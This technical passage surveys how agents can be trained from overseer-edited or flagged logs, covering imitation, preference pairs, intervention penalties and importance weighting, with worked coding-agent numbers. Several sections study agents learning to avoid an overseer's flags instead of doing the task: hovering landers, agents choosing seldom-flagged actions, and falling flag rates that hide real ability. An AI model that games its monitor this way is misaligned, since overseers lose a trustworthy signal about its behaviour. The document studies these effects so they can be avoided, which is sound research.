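A single corrected turn, which is what an editing overseer normally supplies, helped the student more than token-by-token scoring of its own text. Full continuations helped even more, because they show the student how to handle the results of a correction.

Only 37.2% of continuations passed the check, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the surprising drop in the last row mainly to the loss of difficult recoveries. The filter also cut the training text from 14.8 to 3.9 million tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of easier examples from the effect of fewer examples. Still, accuracy on tasks that lacked a needed function fell from 16.0% before training to 6.0% after it, and a shortage of data alone would not normally make a model worse.

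Lauffer and colleagues also filtered runs by their results and did well, but their expert solved 62.3% of the first batch of tasks used to produce the corrected runs. Filtering for success seems to do the least damage when most corrections succeed. For an overseen coding agent, the runs that are hardest to correct may be the most instructive and the least likely to end with passing tests.

### Training on the steps before a correction

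The agent's earlier steps may include the mistake that made the correction necessary, and the evidence on whether to imitate them is mixed. Using the robot's own steps improved intervention-weighted regression. But when Lauffer and colleagues trained on the student's part of each run as well as the expert's, the larger model scored 31.8%, almost the same as before training. The smaller model, tested on a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, scored 17% with or without the student's part.

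A third experiment helps explain the difference. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters compared each of its failed solutions to hard mathematics problems with a reference solution, located its first wrong step and wrote a replacement. On 334 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, the model solved 29 at least once when it continued from the wrong step, and 80 when it continued from the replacement.

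The team then tried several ways of training on these corrections and counted how many of 235 problems the resulting model could solve at least once. The model trained on both the correct steps before the error and the replacement solved 202. The model trained without the earlier steps solved 162, because it tended to begin differently and never reached the point where the replacement applied.

In *InT*, the earlier steps used for training stopped just before the first mistake. In the coding experiment, the student's turns could include a long failed search, and training on them taught the student to search badly. So it makes sense to imitate the steps before the first mistake and to exclude from the loss the mistake and whatever follows from it before the correction. The excluded steps can remain in the context so that the model can see what is being corrected.

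An edited log no longer contains the flagged proposal, and the overseer allowed every step before it. Those earlier steps are plausible training targets, although an overseer that checks for danger will not have caught a wasted search or a wrong diagnosis. Logs in the style of Claude Code need more care because they keep both the refused command and the refusal. Training on everything the agent wrote teaches it to propose the refused commands. Excluding only those commands from the loss avoids this and still lets the agent learn from its recovery after a refusal.

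*InT* also differs from *MobileLLM-R2* on training on the steps after a correction. When Yang and colleagues added the rest of the successful solution to the training data, the number of solved problems fell from 202 to 111. They suggest that copying one continuation narrows the range of solutions the model will try. The model had written that continuation itself, so it may have had little to learn from it, whereas the tool-using student was copying a stronger teacher.

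### Capability loss from another model's text

An editor's replacement may be a good action but poor training data, because the agent would rarely have written it that way. Fine-tuning on it has to shift probability away from the agent's usual wording and reasoning, which can also change the agent's behavior on unrelated tasks.

Yang and colleagues compared how probable several kinds of training text were under the original model. Their one-step corrections were the most probable, and reference solutions by people or by the model Gemini were the least. The corrections were typically under 200 tokens long, in solutions of nearly 7,000. Training on the least probable text made the model's word choices more random, which is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. The original model scored 41.6% on a November 2025 mathematics competition, and reinforcement learning alone raised this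 to 46.5%. The same reinforcement learning gave 49.8% after fine-tuning on one-step corrections, but only 27.5% after fine-tuning on reference solutions.

These results favour small edits over complete rewrites, and edits by the agent itself over edits by another model. An overseer could apply this by telling the agent what is wrong with its command and asking the agent to revise it. The revision has to make sense without the overseer's feedback, which the deployed agent won't see.

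The loss can appear in abilities that nobody was trying to change. During the agent training in *MobileLLM-R2*, the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 68.6% to 52.5%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 67.1%. In that method, the student model writes the text and the teacher model's scores steer the training, so training stays close to what the student would already produce.

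How well this repair works depends on the earlier fine-tuning. On competition mathematics, Zhao and colleagues found that when the earlier fine-tuning had used only other sources' solutions, one round of distillation lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 26.7%, and accuracy reached 54.2% only after four rounds. When the teacher had rewritten a quarter of those solutions, a single round raised accuracy from 43.9% to 54.9%. An agent trained on edits from one model may therefore need some preparation before a different model can teach it effectively.

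A simpler fix is to add text that the agent wrote before any correction, but this can bring back the behaviour that the overseer removed. If 10% of the training data in the coding example came from the original agent's unfiltered choices, the retrained agent would delete the database in 1.45% of steps, nearly three times the rate from the edited log alone, and its average reward would fall from 0.88 to 0.82. The developer can avoid much of this by taking the agent's own text from tasks in which the overseer has nothing to correct, such as explaining code or answering questions.

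### The proposal and the edit as a preference pair

Imitation makes deletion rarer only by making other actions more common. If the log also keeps the discarded proposal, the developer can train on the pair and push the proposal down directly, much as a penalty for interventions would. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, minimises:

−log σ( λ [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

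Here w is the preferred action, l is the rejected action, π₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and λ is a setting that limits how far training moves the model from π₀. When the overseer edits a step, the log contains both actions for the same state, with the edit as w and the agent's proposal as l.

In 1,000 steps of the coding example, the overseer raises 275 flags. In 95 of the resulting pairs, the rejected action is a deletion, and deletion is never the preferred action in any pair. The loss therefore keeps falling as deletion becomes less probable, so training drives its probability toward zero, whereas imitation would leave it at 0.5%. Another 138 pairs compare a fix with a skip, and the fix is preferred in 135 of them. In the remaining 42 pairs, the editor chooses the same kind of action as the agent.

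With a weak editor, the preference pairs can favor the wrong action. Suppose the better agent, which fixes the code 98% of the time, is paired with an editor that skips the test half the time. In 10,000 steps, 245 pairs prefer a skip to a fix and only 50 prefer a fix to a skip, because most flags were false alarms on fixes. Imitating this log raises skipping from 2% to 4%. With λ at a common value of 0.1, the agent that minimizes the DPO loss skips the test almost every time. Developers usually stop training well before that minimum, but DPO pushes the agent toward skipping from the start. Imitation is partly protected because it also trains on the log's many unflagged fixes, which preference training leaves out.

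A pair records which action took effect after a flag, but that action was not necessarily the better one. The developer could compare the two actions by running both in a copy of the environment or by having a stronger model judge them, and keep the pairs in which the edit was at least as good as the original action.

If every preferred action comes from the editor and every rejected one from the agent, the model can also lower the loss by adopting the editor's style, regardless of what the actions do. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both actions can become less probable as long as the rejected action's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability may go to outputs that neither the editor nor the agent wrote.

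Resampling avoids the difference in style, since the agent writes both the flagged draw and the one that passed. The agent's own rates then cancel, and the odds that action a beats action b in a pair are:

(1 − q(a)) q(b) / [ q(a)(1 − q(b)) ]

A fix beats a skip by 19 to 1, which is useful. But the workaround also beats the configuration edit by more than 5 to 1, because the overseer wrongly flags the workaround 1% of the time and the edit 5% of the time. Imitation would need about 40 rounds of filtering to shift the odds that far, while DPO with a small λ can shift them much further in one round.

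Yang and colleagues could have built such pairs in *InT*, where each wrong step and its replacement share the same context, but they trained only on the replacements and relied on later reinforcement learning to discourage the errors. They kept a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reached the right answer. This check raised the number of solved problems from 196 to 202 and the average accuracy on them from 5.1% to 7.7%.

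## Using the intervention itself as a reward or penalty

Training on a preference pair makes the agent's proposal less likely by comparing it with the edit. A simpler method is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the overseer flags a proposal, without using the edit. If flags mark bad actions, the penalty restores the training signal that editing removed.

In the coding example, a penalty of p lowers the expected value of each proposal by p times its flag probability q:

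| Value of proposing | Fix (A) | Skip (B) | Delete (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, no penalty | 0.9975 | 0.725 | 0.6525 |
| Editing, penalty of 0.5 | 0.9725 | 0.475 | 0.1775 |
| Editing, penalty of 5.95 | 0.70 | −2.25 | −5.00 |
| Agent alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | −5.00 |

Subtracting a penalty of 5.95 from the editor's average reward of 0.95 gives deletion its true value of −5. But the same penalty makes skipping the test look much worse than it is, because a flag doesn't show how serious the problem was.

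A small penalty can be enough to correct the agent's preferences. When a fault was too hard for the agent to fix, an overseer that caught nearly every deletion made deleting the database a better choice than skipping the test. A penalty of 0.5 makes skipping the better choice again, no matter how reliably the overseer catches deletions.

False flags do more damage as the penalty grows. The overseer wrongly flags the two sound repairs described earlier at different rates: 5% of the time for the configuration edit and 1% for the workaround. Suppose the configuration edit always works and a failed repair earns nothing. The workaround would then have to succeed about 98% of the time to be the better choice with a penalty of 0.5, but only 76% of the time with a penalty of 5.95.

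If the overseer misses some instances of a harm at random, the average penalty for that harm shrinks, but a larger penalty can compensate. Increasing the penalty will not discourage a kind of harm that the overseer never notices.

### Learning from interventions alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then applies an ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. They argue that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but braking still shows that something had gone wrong.

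They tested this with simulated experts whose judgement could be better than their skill. An expert intervened about 95% of the time when a reference value function rated its own action above the agent's by some margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. On a two-legged walking task, where 100 represents a strong reference policy, RLIF overcame an expert's lack of skill, training an agent that scored 103 with an expert that scored about 20. HG-DAgger, which imitates the expert's actions, reached only 12 with the same expert. RLIF did not overcome poor judgement, and its score fell to 34 when the value function came from a policy that scored about 10.

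When interventions came at random times, they gave no information about the agent's actions, but RLIF still averaged 91 on a hopping task, compared with 109 when the timing was informative. Some of the learning must therefore have come from another source, probably the expert's demonstrations and takeovers, which were also in the training data. On a walking task, random timing lowered the average from 104 to 67.

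After about 20 minutes of training with a person supervising, a real robot arm inserted a peg in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials.

Luo and colleagues also bounded how far the learned policy's value V can fall below the best possible value V*:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V_exp is the value of the expert's own policy, and V_ref is the value of the policy on which the expert bases its judgement. The margin δ is how much worse the agent's action can be than the expert's before the expert objects, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the other two policies. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the overseer becomes more tolerant. The proof also assumes that the overseer applies its test in every state, whereas a monitor for dangerous commands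 ignores most of what a coding agent does.

### A lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied what happens when an overseer is tolerant or checks only some situations. They describe a policy by its visitation distribution d(s, a), the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The distributions that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. The intervention rate is:

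I(d) = Σ d(s, a) q(s, a)

This is linear in d, so its minimum is always on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Training an agent only to avoid interventions moves it to that face but doesn't favor any point on the face over another.

For a single choice by the coding agent, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are always fixing, always skipping and always deleting. With the example's flag probabilities, the lowest point is the corner for fixing. If the overseer flagged only deletions, every point on the edge between fixing and skipping would tie for lowest. If the agent could also reread a file and the overseer never flagged rereading, the lowest point under the original flag probabilities would be a policy that always rereads files.

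Pronovost and colleagues call an overseer informative if all the policies on this face earn similar true rewards. The face would shrink to a single point if the overseer flagged every departure from the best policy, but it would be huge and include many useless policies if the overseer flagged only one bad action in one state.

One demonstration of the problem used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. The overseer stopped the craft when it descended too quickly near the ground. The agent could avoid this by landing gently or by staying in the air. The agent trained with RLIF learned to stay in the air, so it avoided interventions but never landed.

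RLIF's reward in Lunar Lander did not favour landing. Its learning algorithm also gives a small bonus for varied actions. As that bonus shrinks, the method becomes equivalent to learning with a task reward of zero, restricted to behaviour that avoids interventions, so separate training runs ended with quite different behaviours. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to reread files indefinitely.

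### Staying close to the earlier policy

The remedy proposed by Pronovost and colleagues, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the agent's existing policy to choose among the ways of avoiding interventions. It maximises:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( −q(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ]

Here π₀ is the policy before this training, usually learned from demonstrations, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The setting ω determines how much that distance costs. For a single choice, the solution is:

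π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−q(a)/ω)

In the coding example, setting ω = 0.1 raises the share of fixes from 60% to 99.4%. An action that π₀ rarely takes stays fairly rare unless its flag probability is much lower than that of the alternatives.

RIFT's optimal policy has a lower intervention rate than π₀, unless π₀ already has the lowest rate possible. This follows because the distance from π₀ to itself is zero, so a different policy can score higher only by causing fewer interventions. A bonus for varied actions doesn't give this guarantee and can raise the intervention rate if the bonus is large.

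The guarantee does not cover task reward. Success at the task depends on whether π₀ favours useful behaviour among the actions the overseer allows. Pronovost and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing among the policies on a face can be right for every possible reward. They also built a prior policy that contained no information beyond the interventions. It succeeded about half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

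With ordinary priors, RIFT did well. The table shows how often agents landed successfully after training, with the overseer removed.

| Overseer in Lunar Lander | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or noise | 62–66% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of bad steps | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 20% | 95% |
| False flag in 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
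| False flag in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points in most rows, so small differences among them mean little. RIFT also outperformed RLIF on simulated running and walking tasks. Its advantage was largest when the overseer was tolerant and the prior policy was good. RLIF did well when the interventions were highly informative.

RIFT might do worse with a real monitor than in these tests, where the false flags fell on all acceptable steps at the same rate. A monitor for a coding agent is more likely to flag useful work than idle work. Suppose the agent rereads a file in 1% of steps, and the overseer never flags rereading but flags 5% of fixes. With ω = 0.1, RIFT raises rereading to only 2.7% of steps. With ω = 0.01, rereading rises to 71%, because avoiding a few false flags matters more than staying close to π₀. Pronovost and colleagues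 found that ω could vary by a factor of ten or more with little loss, but their overseers never flagged expert behaviour.

The RIFT experiments included some systematic false flags, using rules that a normal expert landing would break. RIFT agents learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. This worked because the rules still allowed a slower landing. The method did not correct for the overseer's blind spots, however. When the rules covered only horizontal criteria, the agents that failed did so by crashing into the ground.

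Some systems end a run after a flag. If the algorithm treats this interruption as the natural end of the task, the agent loses all the reward that would have followed, which acts as a hidden penalty. In one test, success collapsed for this reason even with the explicit penalty set to zero. If the later rewards were mostly negative, the same mistake would instead make ending the run attractive. Pronovost and colleagues avoid the problem by including the estimated value of the next state in the update, as if the run had continued.

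### When overseers step in

RLIF penalises the last step before an intervention, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that people supervising simulated cars sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. Late corrections also make worse demonstrations. With equal amounts of data, a simulated humanoid trained with HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert had intervened promptly and 3,343 when it had intervened late.

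Treating steps without an intervention as good can also fail. Expert intervention learning, an earlier method, treats the steps just before an intervention as bad and more distant steps as good. When interventions were delayed, a simulated car trained with this method crashed or left the road in every highway test, compared with 85% of tests for HG-DAgger. On two other driving tasks, the methods performed about equally well.

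Zhu and colleagues asked overseers to rate afterwards, on a four-point scale, how late they had stepped in. They then trained a cost function on pairs of short driving segments. The function had to assign a higher cost to a segment that ended in an intervention than to one that did not, provided the overseer had been at least as tolerant during the first segment as during the second. The agent trained with this cost function failed in 34% of highway tests, or 58% when the ratings were less accurate.

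*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no ratings. It spreads the penalty over several steps before an intervention, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. The penalty is added to a task reward and applied only to the first few interventions in each run, so that it cannot outweigh the reward for success. In tests on a real robot arm, this made training substantially more efficient. A monitor that checks each command before it runs has no reaction delay, but the cause of a flag can still be many steps earlier, such as the decision to work on a shared database.

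Other researchers have modelled the decision to intervene directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the probability that a person with a preferred action h steps in as:

P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, h) − E[Q(s, a)] − c )

The expectation is over the actions a that the person expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The person steps in when the expected improvement is worth the effort, so not intervening is also informative. In a study with ten people, this model predicted interventions better than a standard neural network did.

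Korkmaz and Bıyık assume in their model that people are roughly expert, know what the robot tends to do, and consider only the current state, but they acknowledge that people may instead wait to see whether the robot recovers. An overseer that reads a coding agent's proposal doesn't have to guess what the agent will do, but the effort c still matters. If reviewing commands is tedious, a person's silence is only weak evidence that a command was good.

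In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, eight people supervising a simulated robot arm tended to intervene when progress had stalled over the preceding steps. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they intervened. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions, like the one in RLIF. However, only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the stalled-progress model took place, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

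In a second study with four people, RLIF failed to learn two simulated tasks within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. In the RLIF experiments, however, a robot arm did learn from a real person, so the result may depend on the task and the operator. If people react to stalled progress, a penalty on the last action is often misplaced. But an overseer who reacts this way would probably have stepped in when the lander hovered, so their interventions would reveal more about the task than those of an overseer who checks only for danger.

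Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the corrective steps a bonus, alongside a task reward. With a single value estimate, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the steps that provoked the intervention, and the robot could learn to get into trouble because a rewarded correction follows. They prevent this by training a second estimate on the task reward alone and using it to value later states. Developers who reward an editor's replacements in a coding log would face the same problem.

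### The cost of training for approval

Rewarding an agent for an overseer's approval rewards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is good. Developers have to weigh this drawback against the benefit of penalizing interventions when the agent will later work alone, since robots trained with a safety filter but no such penalty often failed once the filter was removed.

In the coding example, the policy gradient on deletion is −0.023 without a penalty, −0.057 with a penalty of 0.5 and −0.42 with a penalty of 5.95. The agent therefore learns slowly from a small penalty, though with little distortion. A large penalty speeds up learning but gives the agent a strong incentive to choose actions the overseer seldom flags.

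A better option is to match the penalty to the harm. The penalty for a flagged proposal is then the editor's reward minus what the proposal would have earned, which is 5.95 for a deletion, 0.45 for a skip and −0.05 for a fix. The negative penalty is a small bonus that makes up for a false flag. With these amounts, every proposal has the same value as when the agent acts alone, and the agent gains nothing from approval itself. The developer has to estimate what each proposal would have done, perhaps by running it in an isolated copy of the system. Harms that the overseer doesn't flag need no penalty if the task reward already reflects them, but a reward for passing tests may not reflect a leaked password.

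Once training penalises flags, a falling flag rate no longer shows whether the agent has improved or only learned to avoid being flagged. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *UniIntervene++*, where help from an automated system could hide a robot's real ability. They regularly let the robot work without help and measured its progress. Developers could likewise test a coding agent without its overseer, on copies of real projects where a deletion does no damage.

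## Importance weights and the growth of their variance

Running the agent without its overseer shows directly how it behaves alone, but this requires safe copies of real projects and doesn't use the existing log. Importance sampling estimates the same behavior from the log by weighting each logged sample, so that actions the overseer made rarer count for more and actions it made more common count for less.

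For a single step, the weight is w(a) = π(a)/μ(a). For any quantity g that depends on the action, such as its reward:

Σ μ(a) · [π(a)/μ(a)] · g(a) = Σ π(a) g(a)

The left side is the weighted average over the log, and the right side is the average for the agent acting alone. The weights exist only if every action the agent might choose can appear in the log. This reweighting recovered the agent's true value of 0.25 from the edited log.

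The same weights correct a policy gradient. Weighting the executed actions in the edited log moves the expected gradient on the deletion logit from −0.029 to −0.525, its value when the agent acts alone. The correction is practical for single steps, since about 160 logged steps bring the standard error down to the size of this gradient, compared with about seven for the agent alone.

### From one step to a whole run

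The probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds to the executed action in the same way whoever chose it, so its terms cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, as Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, set out. That leaves a product of step weights:

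W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T

Multiplying the return of each logged run by W and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the return the agent would get without the overseer, and doesn't require a model of the environment.

A refinement uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on actions chosen after it. The later weights average to one, so they add only noise to that reward, and the estimate can leave them out:

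Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (w₁ · … · wₜ) · rₜ

This is the per-decision, or step-wise, form. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes it as an improvement on the whole-run form, but warns that its variance can still easily grow exponentially with the length of the run. For a coding agent whose only reward is a test result at the end, the two forms are identical.

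### The weight for each kind of intervention

Under resampling, π(a) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels:

w(a) = π(a) / [π(a)(1 − q(a)) / (1 − F)] = (1 − F) / (1 − q(a))

The developer therefore needs the overseer's flag probabilities but not the model's likelihood for the command, which may be a product of hundreds of token probabilities. The overall flag rate F differs from state to state. The developer can estimate it for a given state by having the agent propose more actions there and showing them to the overseer without running any. The weight is sensitive to q when q is high. If the overseer flagged 97% of deletions instead of 95%, the weight of a deletion would rise from 14.5 to about 24.

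Under editing, with an editor that ignores the proposal, the weight is:

w(a) = 1 / [1 − q(a) + F · e(a)/π(a)]

Computing an importance weight requires the probability of the logged action under both the agent and the editor. The editor in the example never writes a deletion, so the weight of a deletion is 1/0.05 = 20.

If the log marks the edited steps, the developer can drop them and weight the rest by 1/(1 − q(a)). The agent proposes action a and the overseer leaves it unchanged with probability π(a)(1 − q(a)), so these weights recover π without any likelihoods. But over a run of many steps the weights are multiplied together, and a dropped step has a weight of zero, so the product is zero from that step onward. An estimate based on the final result therefore uses only the runs that the overseer never edited.

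The table applies these rules to the operations described earlier. The mean squared weight is the average of w² over the log, and the last column gives its twentieth power.

| Operation | Fix (A) | Skip (B) | Delete (C) | Mean squared weight | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three draws, then the last flagged one | 0.78 | 1.40 | 7.2 | 1.60 | 1.3 × 10⁴ |
| Resampling until a pass | 0.76 | 1.45 | 14.5 | 2.34 | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
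| Editing, smallest change | 0.80 | 1.22 | 20 | 2.85 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Editing, proposal ignored | 0.73 | 1.69 | 20 | 2.95 | 2.4 × 10⁹ |
| Deferral | 0.80 | 2.00 | 20 | 3.08 | 5.9 × 10⁹ |
| Editing, edited steps dropped | 1.05 | 2.00 | 20 | 3.23 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Least suspicious of three | 0.64 | 4.76 | 100 | 11.8 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Each action adds π(a)w(a) to the mean squared weight, so the deletion contributes 2 of the total of 2.95 under editing. The system in the top row has the smallest weights because it sometimes runs a flagged deletion. Choosing the least suspicious of three draws prevents the most deletions, but it also produces the log that is hardest to correct.

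### How variance multiplies over a run

The weights always average to one, so their variance is the mean squared weight minus one. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same relation in terms of the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the agent faces the same choice at every step and the steps are independent, the mean squared weights multiply across steps, which produces the exponential growth in the last column of the table. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) is named after this growth.

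In a real run, the mean squared weight varies from state to state. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) bounds the total over the run by assuming the worst state at every step, and calls this bound "typically ultraconservative". If a coding agent considered a deletion in only two of its 20 steps and the overseer left the other 18 alone, the mean squared weight for the run under resampling would be about 5.5.

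Effective sample size turns the spread of the weights into a number of samples:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) explains that the effective sample size of a large log of N samples is roughly N divided by the mean squared weight. In the coding example, a thousand independent steps are equivalent to about 430 on-policy steps under resampling and 340 under editing. A million 20-step runs are equivalent to 0.04 of an on-policy run under resampling and 0.0004 under editing.

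Developers of language models also use this measure. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) tracks it to see how far the training data have drifted from the current policy. But an effective sample size calculated from the log can be too high if the log is missing the samples with the largest weights. In the resampling example, half of all 100-step logs contain no deletion, the action with the largest weight. The remaining weights in those logs, 0.76 and 1.45, are so similar that the formula typically gives about 91 effective steps, when the true figure is 43. The average weight in those logs hints at the problem, because it is about 0.91 instead of 1.

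Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the variance estimated from the weighted sample is an unreliable test of accuracy. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it, however different the two distributions are. They prefer to check the largest weight's share of the total weight, but they also give a counterexample to that check, a distribution with half its probability on one point that the sample almost never includes. The same problem arises when an overseer nearly always blocks an action that the agent often proposes.

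### Why the typical error is smaller than the variance suggests

The figure of 0.04 runs is too pessimistic for many purposes. Under resampling, most of the mean squared weight comes from runs with about 12 deletions in 20 steps. The agent alone averages two deletions and would produce 12 less than once in a million runs. Such runs account for most of the variance but have little effect on most estimates.

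Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the number of runs needed is often close to exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log W over runs by the agent alone. In the coding example, D is 0.217 per step under resampling and 0.271 under editing. Over 20 steps, exp(D) is about 76 runs for resampling and 228 for editing, whereas estimates based on the variance are in the millions or billions. The theorem gives the number of runs only to within a margin that depends on how much log W varies between runs. Here one standard deviation of log W corresponds to a factor of about 50 in W, so resampling could easily require several thousand runs instead of 76.

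*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a typical draw from the target becomes small relative to the number of samples. For a million resampled runs, this condition is mostly met, because about 98.7% of the runs the agent would produce alone have a weight below one million. Nearly all of the remaining 1.3% contain five or more deletions, and the log will almost certainly include none of them.

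Without those runs, the usual estimate of the agent's return over 20 steps is on average about 0.25 higher than the true value of 5. A rough calculation that leaves them out gives a sampling error of about 1.4, the same as 30 on-policy runs would give. A million overseen runs are therefore worth about 30 unsupervised ones for estimating an ordinary return, and far fewer for estimating the risk of a run with many deletions.

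Beh and colleagues also explain why importance sampling is so poorly suited to this use. Engineers usually choose a sampling distribution that makes failures more common, so that a small simulation contains many of them. An overseer makes failures rarer in the sample. Beh and colleagues prove that when an event is much rarer in the sample than under the target, there are sample sizes at which plain sampling from the target works and importance sampling fails.

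### Mild and severe overseers

Real overseers flag far fewer actions than the one in the example. Over a long run, the growth in variance depends on how far the mean squared weight per step exceeds one. If the excess is 0.001, the mean squared weight over 1,000 steps is about 2.7, and the log's effective sample size is still more than a third of its actual size. If the excess is 0.01, the mean squared weight over the same run is about 21,000.

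Suppose that the agent proposes one kind of risky action with probability p, that the overseer flags it with probability q, and that it flags nothing else. Under resampling, the excess is:

p(1 − p) · q² / (1 − q)

The next table shows how rarely the agent must propose the action to stay within each limit.

| Flag probability | Excess of 0.001 | Excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 steps | 1 in 50 steps |
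| 90% | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 810 |
| 99% | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 9,800 |

An overseer is therefore severe when it reliably blocks an action that the agent keeps proposing, and mild when it often lets the risky action through or the agent rarely proposes it. Occasional false alarms have little effect because the excess grows with the square of q. For example, wrongly flagging half of all actions 5% of the time adds less than 0.001 per step.

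The flag rate alone does not show whether a log can be corrected, because the mean squared weight also depends on the catch rate and the number of steps. Codex's reviewer denied seven actions in 10,000, and Anthropic's review caught 83% of the actions it was meant to catch in tests. If a system with that flag rate and that catch rate resampled the flagged actions, the mean squared weight would be 1.4 over 100 steps and about 30 over 1,000. With a catch rate of 99% and the same flag rate, it would be about 800 over 100 steps. With a catch rate of 83% and flags on 4% of all steps, it would be about 25 million over 100 steps. Because flags cluster in certain kinds of work, the same log can be easy to correct for ordinary coding and hopeless to correct for the work that most needs checking.

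*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) found a similar boundary for runs that never end. When the environment can change over time, estimation is feasible if the product of the step weights grows more slowly than γ⁻ᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the product can grow by about 1% per step. Beyond this limit, there are problems that no method can solve, however many runs the log contains.

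A developer whose log has too few samples to evaluate the target policy can instead evaluate a policy closer to the logged data. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that, for a fixed number of samples, its bounds also limit how far the target can be from the data. In the resampling example, a target policy halfway between μ and π lowers the mean squared weight from 2.34 to 1.34 per step, and from 25 million to about 330 over 20 steps. The estimate then applies to this intermediate policy, which still partly reflects the overseer's changes.

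### Self-normalised and truncated weights

Another way to reduce the variance is to accept some bias. The self-normalised estimator, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples:

Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights then always add up to one, so one extreme weight can no longer push the estimate beyond the range of the observed returns. Lowering every reward by 2 lowers this estimate by exactly 2, but lowers the ordinary estimate by 2 only on average. Under resampling from a single state, the factor 1 − F also cancels, so the weights can be computed from the flag probabilities q alone. The factor generally does not cancel over whole runs, because different runs pass through different states.

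Normalising the weights introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows. For a quantity between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Wang bound both the bias and the mean squared error by four times the mean squared weight, divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 single steps of the resampling example, the bound is about 0.009. With a million 20-step runs, it is about 100, which is too large to be informative. Normalising also cannot make up for actions missing from the log. A 100-step log with no deletion actions typically gives a value of about 0.83, when the true value is 0.25.

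Truncation caps each weight at some constant c. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2020), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, analysed this in V-trace, a widely used method that also learns a value function. With capped weights, V-trace estimates the value of a different policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to the smaller of c·μ(a) and π(a). In the resampling example, a cap of one produces a policy that deletes the database 0.8% of the time and has a value of 0.82, so it removes almost none of the overseer's effect. A cap of 5, the setting in PipelineRL, gives 3.7% deletions and a value of 0.62, and lowers the mean squared weight from 2.34 to 1.07. The bias does not disappear with more data, and it affects the actions that the overseer blocks most.

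Truncation also biases the policy gradient. When c·μ(a)/π(a) is below one, the gradient treats the action's return as if it were multiplied by that ratio. With a cap of one, a deletion counts as a loss of 0.34 instead of 5. The bias can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the agent proposes a sound fix and a skip equally often, and the overseer wrongly flags 80% of the fixes and none of the skips. The fix then counts as 0.33 and the skip as 0.5, so the gradient favours skipping. Subtracting the agent's true average reward as a baseline would prevent the reversal in this case, but Schmitt and colleagues prove that the truncated gradient has no general guarantee of reaching even a locally optimal policy.

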